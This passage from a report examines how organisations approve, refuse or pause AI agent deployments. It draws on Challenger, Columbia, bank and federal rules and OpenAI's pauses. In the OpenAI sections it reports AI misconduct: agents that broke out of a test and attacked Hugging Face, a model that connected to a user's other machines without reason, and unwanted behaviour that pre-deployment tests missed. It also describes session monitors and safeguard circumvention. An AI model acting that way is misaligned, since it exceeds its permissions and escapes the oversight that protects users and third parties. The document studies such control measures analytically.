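Firms often sent major changes to approval boards, which approved more than 90% of those they reviewed. Some boards rejected nothing all year. The FCA questioned whether the boards were effective, and suggested that many were coordinating changes more than checking them. But a high approval rate is weak evidence that a board is ineffective. Fewer than 4% of the major changes caused an incident, so even a board with perfect foresight would have approved the great majority. Teams may also have improved their changes because they knew a board would see them. Better evidence would be whether boards rejected the riskier changes, and how many they sent back for repair.

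Emergency changes caused slightly fewer incidents than other changes, even though firms shortened some of the usual checks for them. This is evidence against the claim that haste weakens a review. The FCA suggests that staff may be especially careful in an emergency, or may record a new failure under the incident they were already trying to fix. Emergency changes also differ from a product owner's launch under a deadline because staff are trying to restore a service rather than add something new.

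The FCA and DORA both counted failures that people noticed, such as outages, which excessive permissions usually don't cause. An agent that goes live with an administrator key and works as intended would count as a successful change in both sets of data, possibly for years before someone misused the key. The results are therefore better evidence of whether approval boards keep services running than of whether they keep permissions narrow.

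These studies also don't show that organisations would do better with no oversight. The FCA found that at firms whose change governance had been in place for over a year, a smaller share of changes caused incidents. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management correlates strongly with reliable services, but it reports no benefit from referring every change to a board regardless of risk.

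### How slow approvals produce shadow agents

Teams may bypass an approval process they find too slow. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes confidential interviews, each 45 to 60 minutes long, that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, conducted over nine months with 154 executives at 128 organisations. A number of the organisations still reviewed AI projects with procedures designed for six-month IT programmes, even when the work took days. When a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking for it. The report describes policy in this situation as "pushing it underground".

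AWS sells services for running AI and benefits when its customers approve projects faster. The executives were also describing what teams in their organisations did, and the account doesn't include the number of teams that stopped asking. But they had little reason to invent the problem, since it reflects badly on their control of the company.

A sensible team might deploy a shadow agent if it expects waiting for approval to cost more than the risk of discovery. Suppose, using invented figures, that each week without an agent costs a team $5,000 in lost savings, so a four-week wait costs $20,000. The team thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will discover an unapproved agent, which would cost it the equivalent of $50,000. Skipping approval then has an expected cost of $5,000, less than the cost of waiting, so the team deploys the agent without asking. If approval took three working days,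 waiting would cost only $3,000 and the team would ask.

On these figures, the team asks for approval only if the review takes less than a week. Shortening the review is probably easier than making evasion riskier, because the company would have to discover 40% of shadow agents before a month's wait became worthwhile for the team.

A slower review can therefore stop fewer dangerous agents even if it is more thorough. Suppose teams want to deploy ten dangerous agents. A month-long review would detect 90% of those submitted to it, and a three-day review would detect 70%. If 40% of teams avoid the long review, six of the ten reach it and it stops 5.4 on average. If only 5% avoid the short review, it stops 6.65 on average. The long review does better only if fewer than about 26% of teams avoid it. This comparison may still be too favourable to the long review, because a team that expects a refusal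 has an extra reason to avoid it.

Shadow agents are also likely to have broad permissions. A team that is hiding an agent can't easily ask an administrator for a new, narrow credential, so it may run the agent under an employee's account, which may have hundreds of permissions the employee never uses. The approver doesn't know the agent exists, so nobody will narrow its access or set an expiry date for it.

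The same incentives apply after an approved launch. If adding one permission requires another month-long review, an engineer may edit the configuration file instead, as in Akto's example of the support agent. The agent is still on the company's list of approved systems, but the list no longer describes what the agent can do.

Slow approvals can't explain all unapproved AI use. Some employees don't know that they need permission, and others find a tool convenient. Chris Sedore, the chief information officer of Boston University, estimated that 40% to 50% of people there use AI at least weekly, some through the university's own systems and some "going rogue". Most of that is presumably chatbot use. One executive whom AWS interviewed had the impression that unapproved AI was ten times as widespread as unapproved software used to be.

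### Reviews that match the risk

The usual answer is to review harmless projects quickly and spend the time saved on dangerous ones. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because it leaves reviewers too little attention for the changes that need it. It recommends identifying high-risk changes early and giving them more scrutiny, and reserving approval boards for decisions that senior people have to make, such as whether to accept more business risk to launch sooner. Thursday's decision about the refund agent is of this kind, so DORA's objection to boards that examine every routine change doesn't apply to it.

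The saving can be large. In the earlier example, an agent with three functions took two hours to review and an agent with twelve took 26, so a reviewer could examine five small agents and one large one in 36 hours. Dividing a 40-hour week equally among the six would give each under seven hours, which is more than three times what a small agent needs but only about a quarter of what the large one needs.

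Before an AI project starts at Bradesco, a Brazilian bank whose data chief AWS interviewed, staff answer a series of questions about whether it uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must remain involved. The combination of answers determines the project's risk level and controls. In *Balancing Autonomy and Control*, Nägele, Schenk and colleagues used 28 interviews with experts from 15 companies to develop an adaptive approach to a similar problem, in which many teams wanted to work independently but the company still had to control security. Neither source compares incidents before and after a company changed its reviews.

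This approach depends on sorting projects correctly, and a team in a hurry has a reason to describe its agent as harmless. Bradesco's three questions might also miss an agent that handles no personal data and runs overnight in batches but holds a key that can delete a database. An agent's permissions are a better basis for sorting, because an engineer can list them and a reviewer can verify the list without relying on the team's opinion of the risk.

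Sorting by permissions would also change people's incentives under a deadline. The retailer's engineer could best protect the Friday launch by narrowing the key on Wednesday, because the review would be much shorter, and the sponsor would then have a reason to support the change. This only works if the narrower key is quick to make. In the original example it took three working days, so the engineer would have to know the rule before building the prototype.

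Risk also changes after launch. AWS advises organisations to have a person approve an agent's actions at first, to give it more autonomy only once it has proved reliable, and to remain able to withdraw that autonomy. AWS compares this to hiring: "Treat it like probation for a new hire." The comparison supports starting with few permissions. But an agent's good record with three functions is little evidence of how it would use a fourth, so the reviewer would still have to examine the new permission.

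## Case reports from spaceflight, AI laboratories and companies running agents

Unlike surveys and incident counts, a detailed account of a single decision can show what happens when one person objects to a launch and everyone else wants to go ahead. This is especially true if the people who made the decision later had to explain themselves under oath. The fullest such account comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission. It investigated why NASA launched Challenger in freezing weather on 28 January 1986, after engineers had advised against it. A seal in one of the booster rockets failed, and all seven people aboard died.

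### The night before Challenger's launch

Morton Thiokol, a contractor for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, made the boosters. On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the launch pad would be at about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. They worried about the boosters' O-ring seals, because a cold seal is harder and moves into place more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared this to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

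In a telephone conference that evening, the engineers presented their data to NASA managers. On the coldest previous launch the seals had been at about 53°F (12°C), and more hot gas had leaked past them than on any other flight. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching if the seals would be colder than 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

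NASA's managers objected to the reasoning. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch if Thiokol opposed it. Someone pointed out that soot had got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), so cold could not be the whole explanation. Someone else asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the break lasted about 30 minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson repeated their objections until they realised nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching.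 A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Witnesses disagreed about how hard NASA had pushed Thiokol. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data because the recommendation was unacceptable. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, denied this and said Thiokol itself had asked for the break. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer."

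If Hardy meant what he said, Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its original advice. Instead, its managers withdrew that advice within an hour.

### Having to prove the danger

Lund explained that the burden of proof had reversed. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and nobody could prove absolutely that the booster would fail. Lund didn't notice the change until several days later, but Boisjoly had noticed it during the call and considered it the exact opposite of a normal review.

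The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose whoever has to prove their case must show it with 95% certainty. If the launch team has to prove the launch safe, it can launch only when the chance of disaster is below 5%. If the objectors have to prove it unsafe, the launch goes ahead unless the chance of disaster is above 95%. An engineer who puts the chance at 30% will stop the launch under the first rule but not under the second.

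Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, told Boisjoly that he could never have proved the seals would fail, because five of them didn't. Suppose each of six seals had a one-in-six chance of failing. Any given seal would probably hold, but the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%.

The retailer's reviewer would face the same difficulty with the refund agent. In the earlier figures, narrowing the agent's key was worthwhile because it lowered the yearly chance of a $5 million loss by three percentage points. No test run between Wednesday and Friday could show such a small difference, so a sponsor who asks for proof that the agent will do harm will nearly always win. A criterion that forbids administrator keys avoids this problem, because the reviewer only has to prove that the agent has one.

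Placing the whole burden of proof on the launch team would be just as unreasonable, because nobody can prove that an agent is perfectly safe. If a delay costs $100,000 and the possible loss is $5 million, waiting is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of the loss by more than two percentage points. An approver who demanded certainty would refuse a go-live even when waiting would lower that chance by much less.

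Thiokol's engineers had a weak case for the exact number they chose, 53°F. It was the limit of their experience, but they did not know that the seals would fail at that temperature, and even McDonald could see why NASA disputed it. But he could not understand why NASA would accept a launch below 40°F (4°C), which he believed was the lowest temperature the booster was qualified for.

Mulloy also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch commit criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. These criteria were the written conditions a launch had to meet, and none of them covered the temperature of the seals. The 24 flights were weaker evidence than he implied, because even if each had carried a 1% chance of disaster, there would have been a 79% chance of completing them all safely. But his objection to writing rules the night before was fair, because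 everyone can see by then which launch a new rule will stop.

### Which problems reached the person in charge

At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy took part in a call with Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. Mulloy told him that bad weather was driving away the ships meant to recover the boosters from the sea. NASA's written weather limit for the recovery area was advisory, but managers had to discuss any weather that exceeded it. Aldrich decided to launch anyway.

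Mulloy didn't mention the seals to Aldrich. He testified that no launch criterion had been violated and that the people at his level had resolved the issue. Aldrich therefore heard about a threat to some parachutes and other reusable parts, but not about the threat to the crew. The written limit probably explains why Mulloy reported one risk and not the other, though he also thought the seal issue was settled, while the weather was still hindering the ships.

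The Commission's account contains several other chances to see what a written rule did or didn't achieve.

| Subject | Written rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weather in the recovery area | An advisory limit | Mulloy told Aldrich, who decided to launch |
| Damage to seals on earlier flights | A constraint on launches since July 1985 | Mulloy waived it six times in a row, and Aldrich didn't know |
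| Temperature of the booster | A minimum of 40°F | Mulloy applied it to the propellant, which was at 55°F (13°C) |
| Temperature of the seals | None | NASA's managers disputed the engineers' limit, and nobody told Aldrich |
| Surface temperature of the boosters | None | The ice crew measured about 8°F (−13°C) on one booster and didn't report it |

The constraint on damaged seals was the closest thing NASA had to a refusal criterion for the part that failed. It had no effect because the manager responsible for the boosters could waive it, and no procedure required him to tell his superiors. The Commission criticised the lack of a system requiring every level of management to consider such waivers.

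The 40°F minimum failed because its wording could be read two ways. McDonald took it to mean that every part of the booster had to be at least that warm. Mulloy said it referred to the average temperature of the propellant. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much propellant would barely cool in a few very cold hours, however cold the seals became. The retailer could have a similar argument over a ban on "administrator keys" if the engineer gave the refund agent a key with the same twelve functions under a different name.

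The ice crew had an alarming measurement but saw no reason to pass it on, because it wasn't on anyone's list of reasons to stop. Reviewers of AI agents who rely on written refusal criteria could likewise stay quiet about anything the criteria don't mention.

When the seals did come up, the warning became milder each time someone passed it on. Thiokol first recommended against launching. By 5 a.m. the director of Marshall, William Lucas, had heard that some people at Thiokol had been concerned but that everyone now agreed to launch. Aldrich and the two other most senior officials in the launch decision heard nothing. The launch director later said he wouldn't have launched if he had known. That is easy to say after an accident, but the Commission also thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

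### How colleagues received the refusal

Lund testified that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed. Mason said such remarks made little difference to him and probably affected the engineers more than the managers. If both were telling the truth, an expert began to doubt himself because his refusal was met with disbelief.

This fits the claim that approvers need written grounds, since Mulloy complained that Thiokol had none. But nobody can know whether Hardy would have been less appalled if Lund had cited a rule, and Hardy might just have asked for a waiver.

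Boisjoly gave a different reason for falling silent. He believed managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and then decide for themselves, so he saw no point in saying more once they had decided. So when the NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, the silence didn't mean that everyone agreed. An approver who asks a meeting for objections may learn more by asking the reviewer directly and before the most senior person has given an opinion.

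### What the Commission found about the schedule

There is little evidence from the night before the launch that a deadline drove the decision to launch Challenger, though people often tell the story that way. Mulloy acknowledged that he might have asked whether Thiokol expected NASA to wait until April. Boisjoly felt that managers were under a lot of pressure to launch, and when a commissioner asked where it came from, he pointed to the comments during the call.

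After the accident, rumours spread that someone outside NASA had wanted the shuttle in orbit for the president's State of the Union address. The Rogers Commission questioned everyone who had played a key role, and all of them swore there had been no outside pressure. The commission also found no plan for a live broadcast from the shuttle during the speech. The denials aren't conclusive, because the people who made them had a lot to lose, but no witness contradicted them.

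The schedule had clearly affected NASA's reviews over the previous year. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, although the nine flights in 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. It held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous shuttle mission was still in orbit. When that shuttle landed four days later, inspectors found damage to its booster seals, and its brakes also had major damage. The manager in charge of the brakes heard about the brake damage the day before Challenger's launch but did not learn how bad it was until two days after the accident.

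A tight schedule can therefore weaken a review even if the reviewers are as careful as ever, because they have to do it before they have the evidence. The retailer would have this problem if it launched a second agent on Monday, before anyone had read the refund agent's logs from the weekend.

The Commission found a stronger sign of deadline pressure in a project that never flew. NASA planned to use two Centaur boosters, which carried highly volatile fuel, to send two spacecraft to the outer solar system in May 1986. If it missed the launch period, it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. Officials had granted several safety waivers and were considering others. Because of the rush, they had not approved improvements already planned for a later version. After the Challenger accident, NASA set aside more than $75 million to improve the two boosters. The Commission conceded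 that nobody would ever know whether the safety reviewers would have let the boosters fly without those changes.

One of the Commission's remedies was for NASA to change how it set dates. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reproduces the Commission's finding that the country's reliance on the shuttle had put "relentless pressure" on the agency, and its advice to choose a flight rate that matched NASA's resources. For the retailer, this would mean that before the sponsor promises the board a Friday go-live, someone asks the reviewer how long a review takes.

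### Columbia and the date that would not move

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged its wing. This time the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), described pressure to meet a specific deadline, which was to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. The date was realistic when NASA chose it in 2001, and managers assumed they could postpone it. Then delays used up the spare time, until NASA needed ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date, and space station managers recovered some of the lost time by cutting back on testing.

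NASA's upper managers denied that there had been undue pressure, but the workforce felt it and worried about safety, and the Columbia accident board found that the evidence supported the workforce. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, as saying that every manager denied the pressure and every worker reported it. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the surveys of AI deployment, most of which questioned executives and other decision-makers.

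In the summer of 2002, under the same deadline, NASA still grounded the whole shuttle fleet after technicians found faults in one shuttle during maintenance. According to the board, NASA handled these faults well, even though this used up the remaining spare time in its schedule. In October, foam fell off a fuel tank during a launch. NASA officials rejected a recommendation to classify this as an anomaly and instead asked for a study due after the next launch.

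The deadline can't fully explain why NASA took one fault seriously and not the other. Foam had come off the same part of the tank at least five times before without causing a disaster, so NASA had probably also come to accept it as normal (the "normalisation of deviance"). The board thought schedule pressure had at times cut short work on the foam, but didn't claim it was the only cause.

NASA's original written design requirements didn't allow the space shuttle's external tank to shed foam or other debris, but debris hit the shuttle on every flight, and NASA kept flying. The Columbia accident board quoted Richard Feynman's explanation that when engineers can't work fast enough to meet a launch schedule, people change the safety criteria, often with arguments that seem logical, so that they can still certify flights on time.

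Warwick reported that the board wanted NASA to set up an independent engineering authority because the agency had lost its system of checks and balances. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports making the authority independent. Such an authority might also have helped with the constraint on Challenger's seals, provided that its engineers, rather than the booster manager, had to approve each waiver.

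### The burden of proof at OpenAI

A similar dispute about the burden of proof arose at OpenAI in 2025. The company had published a post on its approach to safety that emphasised "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing AI systems and learning from how people use them. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post biased the company towards releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

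If Brundage was right, a safety researcher at OpenAI would be in Boisjoly's position before every release. But Brundage was interpreting a blog post after leaving the company, and his criticism is not evidence about how OpenAI decided on any particular model. There is also a sound argument for iterative deployment, since some faults appear only when people use a system. That argument supports starting with a few users under close monitoring rather than with everybody.

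### A pause in using a successful model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) later described a model that can work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use by employees, the model behaved in unwanted ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

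OpenAI then wrote new tests based on these incidents, trained the model further, and added a monitor that examines a whole session instead of one action at a time. It restored limited access some weeks before publishing its account on 20 July. OpenAI didn't name the person who ordered the pause or give an estimate of its cost.

The model lost access despite its success, which is weak evidence against the claim that an agent that already works is shielded from restrictions. It is weak because the users were OpenAI's own employees, who could presumably go back to older models, and no customer was waiting for the results, whereas customers would stop getting their money if the retailer paused its refund agent.

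The evidence for restoring access was also limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. It judged those they missed to be low in severity. Such a replay can show that engineers have fixed known problems, but OpenAI had paused the model because of problems its tests hadn't anticipated. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

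When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the model may continue. This makes false alarms easy to correct, but it gives the decision to the person who most wants the work finished. In the experiment on permission policies, people who decided case by case often approved actions they should have refused.

### The halt of work on Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some work on Astra, an unreleased model. The company had preliminary evidence that Astra might be able to carry out cyberattacks at a level its written safety framework calls "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

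OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many computing jobs involving Astra also remained paused until engineers could move them to environments that met stricter security requirements. Jobs for safety research had priority.

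OpenAI again wrote only as a company, so outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer refused to let the work continue, whether an executive ordered the halt, or whether anyone objected. It did say that the new requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

OpenAI put the burden of proof on the side that wanted to continue. It acted when Astra might have reached the threshold, without waiting for proof that it had. It also adopted a rule that on-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that one of its monitoring system's most serious alerts is false. Such a rule would have stopped the launch because Thiokol's data were inconclusive.

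Nobody can tell whether OpenAI's written refusal criteria would have been enough to cause the halt without an attack by the company's own agents. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing development when a model reached this threshold. A few weeks earlier, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, although the attack had made the work more urgent.

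The case is also weak evidence about the effect of deadlines. Axios described the timing of Astra's release as unclear, so OpenAI had no public date to miss. A company that had promised customers a product on a specific day would find it harder to stop the release.

The halt was short: Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI had begun releasing Astra a few days earlier, about four weeks after it first announced the restrictions. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had argued in August that the length of a pause matters less than whether a laboratory takes enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard. By that test, four weeks could be too short or longer than necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her argument, also suggested that market pressure might limit how long such efforts last. OpenAI's own account mentions no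 competitor or delivery date.

A company can also withdraw a commitment before having to act on it. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened an earlier promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios.

### Agents with more access than they needed

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also had to reduce the access of systems that were already running. It immediately stopped its most advanced models from working in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume, and some had to be changed first. Its engineers also reduced standing privileges.

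OpenAI switched off nearly everything of one kind, and each job then had to qualify to get its access back. In most attempts to narrow an agent's permissions, an engineer instead removes one permission at a time and has to show that nothing will break. The retailer could apply OpenAI's method to the refund agent by limiting its key to three functions and restoring another only when someone shows that a refund depends on it. This would interrupt some refunds, just as OpenAI's method delayed its research.

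OpenAI narrowed the access of working systems after an attack on another company, when few people could have argued for keeping the old permissions. The case is good evidence that an organisation can make such a change quickly, but much weaker evidence that one would do so before an incident, when the disruption is obvious and the danger is still hypothetical.

Before the attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, much as DORA recommends for software changes, and did not cover every job that used tools. Afterward, it extended the monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models used tools.

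In a smaller case of excessive access, OpenAI found in one replay of its long-running model that the model had connected to the user's other machines under the user's name without a good reason. OpenAI rated this as low-severity, but the model could not have done it if it had permission to use only the machine it needed.

The people involved did not blame deadlines for such excess access. OpenAI did not explain why the standing privileges had existed. The developers in Salomon and colleagues' case had switched off approval prompts for convenience, and might have done so even without a launch date.

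### Refusals that nobody hears about

Investigators study launches that end in disaster, so case reports can make deadlines look more dangerous than they are. Suppose companies launch 1,000 agents, 800 of them under a fixed deadline, and 1% of launches cause a serious incident whether or not there is a deadline. Someone who reads the incident reports will find a deadline in about eight out of ten, even though the deadlines did no harm.

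If deadlines instead doubled the risk, there would be 16 incidents with a deadline and two without, so the share would rise to 89%. A handful of case reports can't distinguish 80% from 89%. To measure the effect, a researcher would also need to know how many of the harmless launches had a deadline. Challenger and Columbia can show how a schedule interferes with a review, but not how often it does or how much risk it adds.

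Successful refusals leave much less evidence. If the retailer's approver stops the refund agent on Thursday and the engineer fixes its key by Monday, no customer loses money and nobody investigates. The retailer also has reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement would embarrass the team and show attackers what kind of mistake its engineers make. Written refusal criteria could be working well in hundreds of companies without outsiders hearing about it. Outsiders may also not hear when the criteria fail because executives override them, if nothing goes wrong afterwards.

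The pauses that companies publish are probably not typical. OpenAI described problems it had found and largely dealt with, which reflects better on it than an account of an executive overruling a reviewer would. People involved in such a dispute may never speak about it unless someone can compel them to. The Rogers Commission could do so, but it was formed only after seven people had died.

Unnecessary refusals are even harder to find, because when a launch is called off, nobody learns whether it would have been safe. If Thiokol had stood by its advice, Challenger might have flown safely on a warmer day, and some people at NASA would have remembered the engineers as overcautious.

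NASA managers postponed Challenger's launch at 12:36 p.m. on 27 January, the day before the accident, because of strong crosswinds. The Commission mentioned no argument about that decision, which appears in its report only because of the accident.

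## Who has the authority to block a deployment

Roger Boisjoly could object to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, but he had no power to stop it. A reviewer of AI agents may likewise be able to document an agent's problems while someone else decides whether to delay its deployment.

### Flagging and blocking

An approver with the authority to block a launch can keep the agent switched off until someone resolves the objection. Kovrr's *Who Signs Off Before the Agent Ships* (2026) argues that most organisations say their reviewers can do this, but the reviewers can only flag a problem, which records an objection without stopping the launch. Kovrr sells AI governance software and gives no figures for this claim.

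An organisation can't tell from job titles which of the two it has. The retailer could find out by asking whether its refund agent would still start if the approver were ill on Friday and nobody had signed. If it would, the retailer has no approval gate, even if it has an approval form.

The retailer could enforce the block technically by issuing the key to the live order system only after the approver signs. The launch would then be blocked by default, which matters if hurried approvers tend to accept the default. But this works only if engineers can't get a live key any other way, and the refund agent's engineer already has one from the prototype.

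The reviewer should record the problem and let the launch proceed if waiting for a key with narrower permissions would cost the retailer more than it would save.

### Has the gate ever refused anything?

Kovrr suggests asking whether an approval process has ever refused anything. It argues that if every submission has passed for two years, the process only documents decisions made elsewhere.

A 100% pass rate is weak evidence about the quality of a review process when few agents have been submitted. Suppose one agent in 25 deserves a refusal and the approver catches every one. The chance of seeing no refusals is still 66% for the first ten agents and 13% for the first 50, though it is almost zero for the first 200. A small company that has approved every agent may therefore still have an effective review process.

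A company can also pass Kovrr's test when its approver has little real power to block a deployment. The approver may have refused three minor experiments but never an agent that a senior executive wanted. A more revealing question is when the approver last refused a project with a powerful sponsor, and whether that refusal was overturned. If the approver has never refused one, the company could submit a dummy agent with an administrator key and an urgent launch date to see whether anyone stops it.

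A block can be temporary. In Help Net Security's *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance*, the security chief Brian Blakley describes how Walmart's technology arm restricted ChatGPT after noticing activity it considered risky. It then evaluated the tool, wrote guidelines for its use and reopened access. Blakley thinks the block worked because it gave the company time to prepare a safer way to use the tool.

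### Denial of authorisation in US federal agencies

US federal agencies could formally refuse new computer systems long before they had AI agents. Under Special Publication 800-37, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised in 2018, a senior "authorising official" reads the system's security plan, an assessor's report and a plan for fixing the remaining faults, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high and nobody can reduce it quickly, the official denies authorisation, and the agency keeps a new system from going live or halts one that is already running.

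The official can also authorise a system with conditions and an end date. A representative may do the preparatory work, but only the official can make the decision and sign it.

NIST writes that authorising officials typically control the system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports. The person who can block a deployment is therefore often someone who wants the system. A separate assessor examines the system's security, and the authorising official decides how independent that assessor must be.

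NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, asks organisations to determine whether an AI system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. It also makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risks. But it doesn't create an official who can refuse a deployment, so the retailer could follow it by having the refund agent's sponsor approve the launch on Thursday.

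In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. OMB gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices, including tests before deployment and an impact assessment, and told them to stop using high-impact AI that didn't comply.

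An agency's chief AI officer could waive one of these practices, but only with a written finding that following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency had to track its waivers and report them to OMB. NASA had no such requirement for Larry Mulloy's waivers on the shuttle's seals. However, OMB also made chief AI officers responsible for promoting AI in their agencies, so an officer who grants a waiver may also have a reason to want it.

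### Effective challenge in banks

Bank regulators have long recognised that a reviewer needs influence as well as knowledge. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the models banks use for tasks such as predicting loan repayment. The guidance, SR 11-7, called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them corrected.

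According to SR 11-7, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The regulators recommended separating the challengers from the developers and paying people in ways that encourage challenge, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would suggest. They also wanted the staff who control model risk to have authority to restrict a model's use.

The regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still recommends effective challenge by people with expertise, enough independence to remain objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". It warns of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop models and those that validate them. But its section on roles no longer calls for control staff to have the authority to restrict a model. A challenger with enough standing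 may still be able to stop a model, though standing is harder to verify than written authority.

The new guidance isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

Banks should generally validate a model before they first use it, but the regulators accept exceptions, for example when there is an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the relevant people, and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it closely. This is reasonable if the need is real, but the guidance doesn't specify who decides that, and a sponsor like the retailer's would surely describe Saturday's sale as urgent.

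In a footnote, the regulators exclude generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because it is novel and changing rapidly, and leave each bank to determine its own controls. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, regulators will request information about banks' use of such AI "in the near future".

By October, US regulators were asking banks how they monitor and approve the actions of AI agents, and how they can shut the agents down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times based on unnamed sources.

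The OCC then issued a separate framework for these systems, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November to help its examiners evaluate how banks use them in ordinary business. Despite its name, the framework covers technology that people previously called artificial intelligence, including agents that make payments or answer customers. One of its 16 components covers internal audit and independent challenge (OCC, 2026), so the idea from 2011 now extends to agents.

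*OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that a human reviewer may need the authority to reject, modify, pause or halt an agent's action. The reviewer also needs enough information and time, because a large volume of approvals can make oversight ineffective. This authority covers the actions of an agent that is already running, so a bank could satisfy an examiner on this point and still have nobody who can refuse a go-live.

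The OCC judges agents by what they can do rather than by how advanced they are. In one of its examples, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The refund agent would probably be high risk by this standard because it pays out money.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* still advises banks to set up approval procedures for new AI applications and for material changes to existing ones. The advice about changes would cover the edited configuration file in Akto's example.

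### Staged deployment

The Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies have issued guidance specifically on AI agents, which CISA (2026) announced in the United States on 1 May. They advise organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. They also say that the people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need human approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent.

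Like AWS, the agencies recommend deploying an agent in stages, expanding its access and autonomy as it performs reliably and reducing them after a failure. The refund agent might start by looking up orders and drafting refunds for staff to issue. It could later issue refunds of up to $50 itself, and larger ones after that.

Staging would reduce the conflict over the retailer's deadline. The agent would start with a read-only key, which may be quicker to make. The sponsor could then announce on Friday that the agent is working, while the engineer finishes the narrower key that it needs to issue refunds. Staging could also make it easier to restrict the agent later, because everyone would have accepted from the start that its permissions might be reduced after a failure.

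But each stage is another go-live, and the agencies don't specify who may refuse one. A policy could make the product owner responsible for the risk without giving anyone the power to overrule them. The retailer would have to decide for itself who has that power, preferably before the first stage succeeds and people start asking for the second.

The agencies go further and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this could rule out the refund agent, which handles customers' money and reads their records. They also want organisations to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. An approver could cite this advice when refusing a launch, but it is general guidance that a sponsor is free to reject.

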